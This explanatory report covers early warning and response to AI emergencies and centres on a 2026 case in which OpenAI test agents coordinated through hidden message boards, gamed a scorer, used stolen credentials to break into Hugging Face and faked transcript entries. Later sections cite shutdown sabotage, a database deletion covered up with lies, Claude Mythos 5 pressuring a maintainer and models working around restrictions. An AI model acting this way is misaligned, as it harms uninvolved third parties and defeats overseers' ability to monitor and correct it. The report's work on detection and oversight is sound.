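# What a standing watch-and-response team needs to act in a fast-moving AI crisis

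## What is a watch-and-response team, and what kind of AI emergency would it face?

A watch-and-response team is a small permanent group that watches for early signs of an emergency and has an agreed way to start a response. Public health agencies and computer security centres have had people in this role for decades. For artificial intelligence (AI), the role is still mostly a proposal, although a few groups do parts of it. One is Sentinel, a small team of forecasters who look out for large catastrophes. An AI watch-and-response team would face emergencies that an AI system causes, or that people cause with its help, and that move fast enough for a day's delay to matter.

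The team has four jobs. First, it has to notice that something unusual is happening, either through its own monitoring or because someone calls. Second, it has to verify that the report is true and that AI really plays a part. Third, it has to decide whether the matter is serious enough to escalate, meaning to pass to people with more authority or resources. Fourth, it has to act. For a small team that owns no data centres and often has no power to give orders, this will mostly mean getting other people to act, such as by calling the company, briefing a minister or asking a cloud provider to cut off a customer.

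Other institutions already do parts of this work, but they don't cover all of it. A regulator writes rules and enforces them, usually over months. A model evaluator, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, tests what a model can do, often before its release. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), a write-up of a closed discussion among 36 experts in London, describes a split in which safety institutes have technical expertise but no enforcement powers, while regulators have the powers but lack the expertise to use them well. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, warn that models may operate differently in a test than in use, so a clean result before release doesn't settle how a model will behave afterwards.

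An incident database is even less like a team on watch. The AI Incident Database, which dates from 2018, logged a record 253 incidents in 2024, according to The Independent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news stories into incidents and hazards. A typical entry, the OECD's *Experts Warn of AI Systems Evolving Beyond Human Understanding* (2026), summarises a warning from two researchers and explains how it was classified. Such records help people study patterns, but they don't provide someone on duty overnight with a list of people to call.

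### How the idea arose

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, July 2024) made an early and fairly complete case for preparing. It borrowed from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or date. Wasil, Smith and colleagues wrote a scenario, then asked how the US federal government would find out about it and what it could do.

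They wrote three scenarios in detail. In one, an AI system speeds up AI research until its developer can no longer control it. In another, a foreign power steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model with safeguards against helping to make biological weapons, and within months people find a cheap way around the safeguards.

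Wasil and colleagues divided preparedness into detection, escalation and response, and found gaps in all three. At the time, companies had to report their safety test results to the government, but a company that discovered an alarming ability outside a formal test did not have to tell anyone. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to call, and a senior official might not see why an AI that does AI research is a security matter. As for response, national security officials had only recently begun to think about many of these cases.

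Their proposed remedies included regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline with trained staff, and emergency drills. They also proposed an AI emergency preparedness office, which would forecast dangerous capabilities, maintain the plans and alert the President. This office would be close to a watch-and-response team, but with a wider remit. These were all proposals, and the scenarios behind them were invented. They argued that the scenarios were plausible but did not estimate how likely they were.

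Since then, incident reporting has moved from proposal towards law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and the incident-reporting article of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. The capacity to respond has lagged behind. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that each of these laws assumes the recipient of a report can attribute, contain and remedy what a company reports. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, finds that the US has no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

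### Incident, emergency, crisis

These three words overlap in ordinary speech, but a team needs to keep them apart because each kind of event involves different people. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a 2025 explainer by Nguyen for The Future Society draws the distinction and makes crisis preparedness a goal of AI governance. One workable way to distinguish them is by what the event demands of the people responding to it.

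An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. This is roughly the OECD's definition. The AI Incident Database uses a wider one that includes alleged harms and near misses, meaning events that caused little harm but could easily have caused much more. The EU's narrower category of "serious incident" requires death, serious harm to health, or similarly serious damage. Under any of these definitions, the people responsible can usually handle an incident through their normal channels.

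An emergency is a situation that is causing harm or is about to, and in which waiting makes things much worse. Wasil and colleagues call such situations "time-sensitive." A crisis is an emergency that normal decision-making can no longer handle. According to Chatham House, the British policy institute, authority in a crisis temporarily concentrates in a few officials or technical experts, who can bypass the usual vetoes. Where others contest that authority, the response fragments or stalls.

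A coding agent wiping one firm's database is an incident. If the same fault is rapidly spreading through thousands of firms, it is an emergency. It becomes a crisis if it takes down payment systems in several countries whose governments can't agree on who may order the agent shut off.

Another way to sort events is by size. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event that causes death, injury or property damage on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. It also reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Sorting by size suits national planners, who must compare different kinds of disaster. It is less useful to someone on watch, because by the time the damage is large enough to measure, most of the harm the team could have prevented has already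 happened.

### Three kinds of emergency

Loss of control is the kind of AI emergency that gets the most attention and has the least settled meaning. Here it means that an AI system acts outside its permitted limits and its operators cannot stop or reverse it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds that legislation and company safety policies use the phrase without a shared understanding that anyone could act on. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) copying itself to rented cloud computers. The example raises the questions of who would detect the copying, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power would force the cloud provider to shut the machines down. Part of what this definition describes has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents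 under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues rated which of 13 government capabilities each of their scenarios would require. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once, with no realistic substitute for any of them. If that is right, a state with most of the necessary capabilities may still be unable to respond effectively. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, and they say the results are tentative. Their reasoning still seems sound, because finding an escaped model doesn't help if nobody can make the cloud provider act.

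People can also use AI to attack. In late 2025, state-sponsored groups began using AI tools to run cyber-espionage campaigns with considerable autonomy. Such attacks are probably the easiest kind of AI emergency for existing institutions to recognise, because they have a culprit and victims, and cyber agencies already deal with both. When Gomez and colleagues tested their own escalation criteria on ten cases, the espionage case triggered escalation immediately. Recognition is more likely to be difficult earlier, when the first signs look like any other break-in and nobody yet knows that AI is doing much of the work.

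The remaining kind, harm that builds up across many users, looks least like an emergency. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single one of these conversations would set off an alarm. Gomez and colleagues call such cases standing conditions, meaning real and continuous harms with no clear beginning or end. Treating the condition itself as an emergency would keep the team on permanent alert, but ignoring it would leave a large harm unnoticed. They propose watching for an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or spread, because a sudden jump gives the team a starting point. The surge of non-consensual sexual images from the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour, was such a jump.

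### The vocabulary of alarms

In the escaped-model example, a developer's servers might begin sending very large files to an address nobody recognises. That is a precursor signal, an observable event that tends to come before an emergency and leaves time to act. It is also an indicator if the team had written down in advance that such a transfer would suggest an emergency is developing. The log entry proving that one took place last night is an indication. A threshold sets what must follow and when. For example, any unexplained transfer large enough to hold a model's weights might require a call to the developer's head of security within the hour.

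A false alarm is an alert raised when no emergency is developing. The best-known example is also the first entry in the AI Incident Database. According to The Independent, on the night of 26 September 1983 a Soviet early warning system showed the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, five incoming missiles. His instructions were to alert his superiors, but he distrusted the computer and didn't. He was right, because the system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. In the terms used here, the system detected a possible emergency, the alert met the threshold for escalation, and only Petrov's attempt at verification kept it from being escalated.

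A missed alarm is an emergency for which no alert came in time to help. It can happen even when information is available. According to the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, before the attacks of 11 September 2001 a memo had flagged an unusual number of people of interest at Arizona flight schools, and intelligence reports pointed to an imminent plot. Working out what these warnings meant seemed urgent only in hindsight.

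How often a team errs in either direction depends heavily on the base rate, the share of events it examines that are real emergencies. If a team examines 1,000 reports a year, two of which describe real emergencies, even a very good filter that catches both and wrongly flags just 2% of the others will produce about 20 false alarms. Only one alert in eleven will be genuine.

### The time condition

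Whatever the kind of emergency, a response only helps if it arrives while there is something left to save. Put as a formula:

*hours to notice + hours to verify + hours to decide + hours to act < hours until harm becomes irreversible*

Both sides count from the moment the emergency begins, which may be well before anyone on the team hears of it.

In an example with invented numbers, a model copies itself to a rented server at hour 0. By hour 36, it will have spread to so many providers in so many countries that nobody can shut down every copy. An engineer notices unusual traffic at hour 14 and takes 8 hours to confirm what it is. Settling who has the authority to order a shutdown takes another 12 hours of phone calls, and the cloud provider takes 6 more to carry it out. The shutdown is finished at hour 40, 4 hours too late to contain the model.

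| Step (hours) | As things stand | Authority settled beforehand | Faster noticing | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 14 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Verify | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Decide | 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Act | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 33 | 23 |

As things stand, the shutdown comes four hours too late. Either halving the delay in noticing or settling who has authority would be enough to fix this, though settling authority saves more time. Experts at The Future Society's London session made the general point that unclear authority wastes critical time. If the model spreads faster and the window is only 24 hours, the team needs both changes, and has just one hour to spare with them.

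For comparison, Wasil and colleagues give the government 48 hours after detection to halt a dangerous system's development, secure its weights and assemble experts. In the invented case, those 48 hours would end at hour 62. Under the scheme in *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), the AI company promptly notifies a government agency, which then takes steps to contain the incident, so the total response time also includes at least one handover delay between organisations.

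The right-hand side of the formula is harder to estimate. Gomez and colleagues break irreversibility into layers, asking whether people can still contain the event, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. With the escaped model, containment is the first of these to become impossible, so it sets the deadline even if engineers could later repair every computer the model touched. Nobody on the team will know that deadline exactly. The team can reduce the left-hand side somewhat by preparing to act while it is still verifying, but it will then sometimes disrupt people's work over a false alarm.

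Some emergencies can't be contained, however fast a team responds. Several participants in the London discussion doubted that detecting and then responding can work at all for the gravest cases, however early the detection. The biological weapons scenario of Wasil and colleagues supports this doubt. In that scenario, the company can't undo the release once it publishes the model's weights, months before anyone finds the way around the safeguards. A team that starts responding when the workaround is discovered is too late. It would have needed to act on a warning before release, when some of the company's scientists were arguing that the safeguards wouldn't hold.

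## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about noticing trouble in time?

OpenAI also had warnings before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. (An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools.) OpenAI's monitoring raised two alerts in the two weeks before the break-in, and the company looked into each one and let its testing continue. Hugging Face noticed the attack first. A week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI learned, partly by luck, that they were its own.

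### The alerts before the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent.

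The isolation had failed well before July. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking for it in a software store shared by many agents. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time a team inside OpenAI saw some of this happening.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged systematic probing of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store to leave each other messages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the store and crashed it, which led to another alert on 5 July. Responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it had found, told the vendor about the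 flaw and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders did the first two of a watch-and-response team's four jobs by noticing the activity and correctly identifying its cause. They then made the wrong decision, which is understandable because agents on a hacking test are supposed to probe things, so probing looks like the test working as intended. The message board is harder to explain as normal test behavior, because these agents weren't supposed to be in contact at all. But OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detection and response were unaware of the board and its significance even after the July outage, so whatever the responders recorded on 27 June hadn't alerted those leaders to it. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

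### From first message to shutdown

Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later went to OpenAI to reconstruct what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives both 7 and 8 July as the start date of test runs that launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July agents reached the internet again, and that evening one of them started a new message board to ask for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

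The attack grew out of the agents' effort to cheat on a test by fooling the program that scored it. They looked for clues about the program on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, an agent extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part.

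OpenAI dates that first leak to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By 16:07 agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several of its computer clusters. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the victim's side by the IT firm noze, says Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 44% of them on that Saturday. The last came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face therefore took about 58 hours from the first leak to shut the agents out, and most of those hours fell on a weekend.

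A pattern of weak signals revealed the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that sorts the company's security data, and dates it to "earlier this week", probably the Monday, since the disclosure came out on a Thursday. Some of the signals had arrived sooner. According to noze's summary, several security systems detected parts of the attack, but their alerts got too low a priority and nothing connected them while the attack was under way. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports instead that the system did connect the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. In both accounts, the warning was slow to reach a person. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

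The attack was hard to spot. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the early probes looked unconvincing individually, and each fell below the threshold for escalation. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as explaining that thousands of failed attempts also surrounded the few that worked. To verify the attack, Hugging Face wanted AI models to help it read the logs, but the commercial ones it tried refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one. It switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

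### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and that it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day. It did so as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. (A timeline drawn from a talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July.)

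At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside the company's research systems, which agents were by then breaking into as well. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, but had no reason yet to suspect that Hugging Face was involved. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack on its systems, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

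OpenAI took about 276 hours to notice, counting from 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when agents regained access to the internet. It began shutting the runs down less than six hours later, so noticing accounted for 98% of the total time. Faster decisions on 19 July would have saved almost no time, but a different decision on 27 June might have prevented the whole attack. Finishing the shutdown took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had stopped everything that used this family of models, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

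OpenAI's first public account gave a different impression of who noticed. According to the paraphrase in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity, Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and the two teams then connected. Each part is defensible, but Hugging Face was about six days ahead, and the alert that started OpenAI's response came from activity that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

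### What an outside team could have known

| Date (2026) | What happened | What an outside team could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents contact one another, then reach the internet | In practice nothing, although they created a repository on Hugging Face |
| 27 June | First alert; OpenAI lets the run continue | Nothing |
| 5–7 July | Second alert; OpenAI makes repairs and resumes testing | At most, from the vendor, that a software flaw existed |
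| 8 July | Agents get back online and start the main message board | Nothing |
| 10 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials | That the credentials were in public view |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing recognisable, although they kept some stolen data in public datasets |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | Nothing, unless Hugging Face had called |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | That an AI system had attacked, but not whose |
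| 19–20 July | OpenAI stops the runs and makes the connection | Nothing new |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | Whose models attacked, and roughly why |
| 27–28 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline; OpenAI adds details | What happened at Hugging Face, almost hour by hour |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives a talk at Black Hat, a security conference | That agents had been communicating since May |
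| 26 August | METR and Redwood researchers publish their report | How many agents took part, and how they reasoned |

Analysis of public information alone, known as open-source intelligence, would have produced nothing useful before 16 July, three days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Even at the end of July, the public did not know exactly when OpenAI had realised that its models were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The 27 June alert is missing from Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk, so it probably became public only with OpenAI's technical report.

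An outside team could have done most good between 16 and 20 July. Hugging Face guessed at the time that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards broken or an open one with none, and either would have suggested that a criminal was using it. The press, including Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), was treating the breach as a landmark in AI-led hacking. A team with contacts at every frontier developer could have asked each one whether any agents in its tests might have got out the week before. OpenAI might well have answered no in good faith. But its responders knew about the message board and the outage, and Hugging Face had the server name in its records, though it isn't clear from when. Someone who had seen both companies' evidence would have had a decent chance of making the connection before 19 July, when the agents got deeper into OpenAI's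 own systems. A legal duty to report incidents would have brought that evidence together only if it had covered the June and early July alerts, because until 19 July OpenAI did not know that it had anything else to report.

### How good the evidence is

The figures for the scale of the attack come from Wijk and colleagues, a group from outside OpenAI who spent six days at the company over three visits. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They had to reconstruct the times of many events, and they warn of small errors. A small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. Because the transcripts were so long, the group gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

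Agents had also worked out how to make a transcript show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. The researchers found only small tests, but they can't rule out larger fakes, because better ones would have been harder to find. This casts little doubt on 700 as a rough count of attackers, but it matters to anyone who hopes to monitor AI agents by reading their records.

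The evidence about noticing is weaker. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers agreed to leave out how the company detected the incident and responded to it. They also did not check OpenAI's technical report. Everything known about the 27 June alert, including why staff let the run continue, therefore comes from OpenAI. The company could also remove non-public information from the researchers' text, although they say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their findings.

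Hugging Face's timeline is also one party's account, as noze points out, but the two sides agree on when the attack ended. Tech Trenches dates the containment to 16 July, but the transcripts support Hugging Face's date of 13 July.

### Two smaller cases

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident that July. In a test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Asking a model about an action is evidently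 a poor way to predict whether the model will take it.

In the other case, a tiny one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). On 9 October Anthropic described a wider set of such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

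Two months is more than five times as long as OpenAI took in July, for an event with almost no consequences. But small events can be harder to notice. Thousands of agents crash servers and set off alarms, while a single web form does neither, and a false tip from an AI looks like any other junk to whoever receives it. The three incidents reached a hosting company, a software maintainer and a police department, none of whom had any part in the test. A team that made it easy for such people to report odd behaviour would have had a lot of spam to read, but it would also have had a source of warnings that didn't depend on the developer noticing first.

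### A near miss or a freak event?

OpenAI has described the July attack as both an isolated event and a warning. Its update of 28 July reported no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, and Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reads that update as presenting an isolated event. A month later, OpenAI was calling the attack a "warning shot" (Muncaster, *Infosecurity Magazine*, 2026). OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, but it also warns that criminals will soon use groups of agents deliberately.

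The main argument for calling the incident minor is that the damage was limited. The agents accessed five datasets of test solutions, some source code and many credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, an engineer who co-wrote Hugging Face's technical timeline, told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud systems was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. According to Tech Trenches, Hugging Face also considered the weaknesses ordinary ones that a capable human attacker could have found. OpenAI adds that in later experiments the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That result is more reassuring about ChatGPT than about internal prototypes, which ran without those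 protections and did most of the attacking.

Facts published since July make it hard to see the incident as an "isolated event". In May, agents on an unrelated task had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator control using material that earlier agents had left behind. That same day, agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Wijk and colleagues, who had the transcripts, found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in because they expected it to help the other agents. This is evidence against Forlini's suggestion that the agents may not even have thought of what they did as cheating.

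"Near miss" seems the right term for this incident. It was not a loss of control by the definition used here, since OpenAI was able to stop the runs once it knew about them. The harm stayed small largely because of the goal the agents were pursuing. Wijk and colleagues link the drop in activity on 12 July to a large share of the agents' runs ending at about the same moment, for reasons the researchers could not establish, and to the agents having found little on Hugging Face that helped them fool the scorer. Neither was a response to an alarm. If the agents had been pursuing something that could not be undone, there would have been far too little time to stop them. In the earlier invented example, the escaped model could no longer be contained after 36 hours, and at OpenAI's pace in July the first alert would have come ten days after that.

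## Which signals should the team watch?

OpenAI's responders saw two signs on 27 June, the probing and the agents' messages, and gave the messages too little weight. Weighing two such signs against each other is hard while an alert is open and a test is on hold. Military intelligence has a method, called indications and warning, for doing much of this weighing beforehand, and several groups are now adapting it to AI.

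### Working back from an attack

American intelligence agencies began listing the warning signs of a Soviet attack in about 1948. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators* (1959) explains how analysts chose the signs. They worked backward from an attack to the steps the Soviet Union would have to take before it was ready to fight, and listed each step as an indicator. They also asked which steps a country would be unlikely to take unless it had already decided on war, and what they would accept as proof that a step was under way.

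They then planned separate lists for different observers. Embassy staff in Moscow, for instance, might notice closed subway stations or fire engines missing from their usual places, either of which could mean the city was preparing for an air raid. Another list would cover things a traveller could see from a train window. When a few signs fitted a pattern, the analysts could use the lists to work out what else should be happening and send people to look for it.

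The same reasoning applies to an escaping model. To run beyond its developer's reach, the model has to get hold of its own weights, find a route out of the developer's network, obtain a computer somewhere else and start running there. The developer's storage and network logs would show the first two steps. Getting the computer takes an account and a payment, or a stolen password, and the cloud provider has records of those. The public can see hardly any of this.

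Apollo Research looks at an earlier stage, which it calls a state of vulnerability. In this state, AI systems have, or could get without help, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. A team that accepts this reasoning should also watch slow developments, such as which power grid operators and government offices are giving AI agents more authority.

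Cold War analysts knew the method's limits well. Patton sorted indicators into four stages by how close they were to an attack, but later analysts mostly dropped such stages because real crises didn't follow them. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for over three months. The Soviet Union took only days to prepare before it crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956. Analysts also learned to expect only a fraction of the indicators on a long list to appear in any one crisis, and to detect only some of those.

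The Cold War analysts could study Soviet military doctrine and what the Soviets had done in earlier crises, while an AI team must rely mostly on logic and a few near misses. An escaping model may also give fewer signs beforehand, more like a missile than a tank division. Patton admitted that his colleagues had found no satisfactory indicators for missiles, and he worried that newer weapons would shorten the time between decision and attack and leave less activity to observe.

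### Seven indicators of loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has made the most direct attempt to apply the method to AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven indicators, drawn up after four closed meetings with people from AI companies, research groups and universities.

| Indicator | What the AI system does |
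|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues goals its operators don't share while appearing to share theirs |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight, or gets people or other AI systems to help it around controls |
| Deception | Systematically gives people false beliefs, by misstatement or omission |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains tools, permissions, data or human help beyond what it is allowed |
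| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that gave good results in training but is the wrong one |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually departs from its intended behaviour over repeated use and updates |

They also collected eleven documented cases. For deception, they describe a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to cover the loss and wrongly told its operators that they couldn't restore the data. For self-preservation, they cite an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made sabotage rarer, but some models still did it.

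A simple video game provides a clearer example of goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to the middle, the program ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned to go there rather than to collect coins.

The three cases differ a good deal as evidence, because the database belonged to a real company and the other two cases come from experiments. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have already occurred, but they assign none of their eleven cases to unauthorised resource acquisition. The July break-in is a later example of it, since OpenAI's agents used credentials they had no right to use. The Mythos 5 incident at the UK AI Security Institute is a newer case of deception and attempted manipulation. According to Scientific American, when people challenged the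 model over its malicious code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

A larger problem with using the seven behaviours as a watch list is that, unlike Patton's indicators, they aren't steps an adversary has to take. They could point towards a loss of control, but an AI system could escape without several of them, and could deceive its users every day without escaping. Several also can't be observed directly. A log can show actions that might amount to scheming, for example, but someone has to interpret them. Resource acquisition comes closest to Patton's indicators because it leaves traces such as unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests. The team would have to translate the other six into things someone could observe.

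### Five tests of a good indicator

A small team can't watch everything, so it needs to choose indicators based on five properties: how much lead time an indicator gives, how well it distinguishes an emergency from normal life, whether the team can see it, what resources it takes to watch, and how easily someone could fake or hide it.

A signal is useful only if it gives the team enough lead time to respond. In the invented example of the escaped model, the team had 36 hours before containment became impossible and took 26 hours to verify, decide and act, so a signal had to appear by hour 10. If someone had settled the question of authority beforehand, it could have appeared as late as hour 20. In the real events of 2026, OpenAI's agents first exchanged notes about two months before the break-in, but they posted the stolen credentials less than a day before it.

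**Separation.** An early experiment shows how signs can look alarming without helping an analyst work out what is happening. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner took 28 war indicators from a list of 123 kept by the National Indications Center, the American office that watched for a Soviet attack. Five experienced judges scored each indicator from −2 to +2 on how strongly it undermined or supported each of seven explanations, which ranged from a surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent.

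Ramsey and Boerner then averaged the scores for eight of the indicators. The averages differed clearly between general war and limited war, but barely between limited war and guerrilla warfare. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July, when it had plenty of evidence of an AI-driven attack but couldn't tell whether a criminal was behind it. Some of the disagreements among Ramsey and Boerner's judges disappeared once the judges agreed on what the explanations meant.

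The likelihood ratio puts a number on this property:

*likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the signal in an emergency ÷ chance of seeing it when there is no emergency*

Suppose that a signal appears in 80% of emergencies and in 4% of ordinary cases. Its ratio is 80 ÷ 4, or 20. To find out what the signal means on a given day, the team multiplies the ratio by the odds of an emergency before the signal appeared:

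*odds after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio*

Suppose the odds of an emergency are 1 to 1,000, and the team sees a signal that is twenty times as common in emergencies as at other times. The odds rise to 20 to 1,000, or 1 to 50, which is a probability of just under 2%. Because emergencies are so rare, there is still about a 98% chance that nothing is wrong.

A second signal with the same ratio would raise the probability to about 29%, and a third to about 89%. These figures hold only if the signals are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely for some reason unrelated to an emergency. Repeated reports of the same thing aren't independent. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, describes nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions or deceiving people. All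 of them come from a single study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). A team that treated the entry and the study as separate warnings would count the same evidence twice.

Nobody has measured these ratios for AI emergencies. Too few have occurred to show how often a signal precedes one, but a team could sensibly use its first few quiet months to count how often the signal appears when nothing is wrong.

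Ramsey and Boerner acknowledged that their experiment left out how likely analysts were to detect each indicator. For AI, this may matter more than anything else. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists and rated 12 traces of an AI system outside human control on how feasible they are to watch for and how much they would reveal. They rated the system's unexpected replication across computers as highly revealing but hard to watch for unless a regulator has access to the data. They also write that outsiders could monitor it without help from the leading AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with that rating.

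Some traces of AI agents' activity are public. In September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have kept finding such sites since then. Anyone could open the pages, but knowing what to look for probably helped a great deal.

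The absence of a signal is also more reassuring when the team is more likely to see the signal if it occurs. If the team would always see the signal in the example above, its absence would lower the odds of an emergency from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,800. If the team would see only half of such signals, not seeing one would lower the odds to only about 1 in 1,600. For a team without access to developers' logs, a day without signals is therefore weak evidence that there is no emergency.

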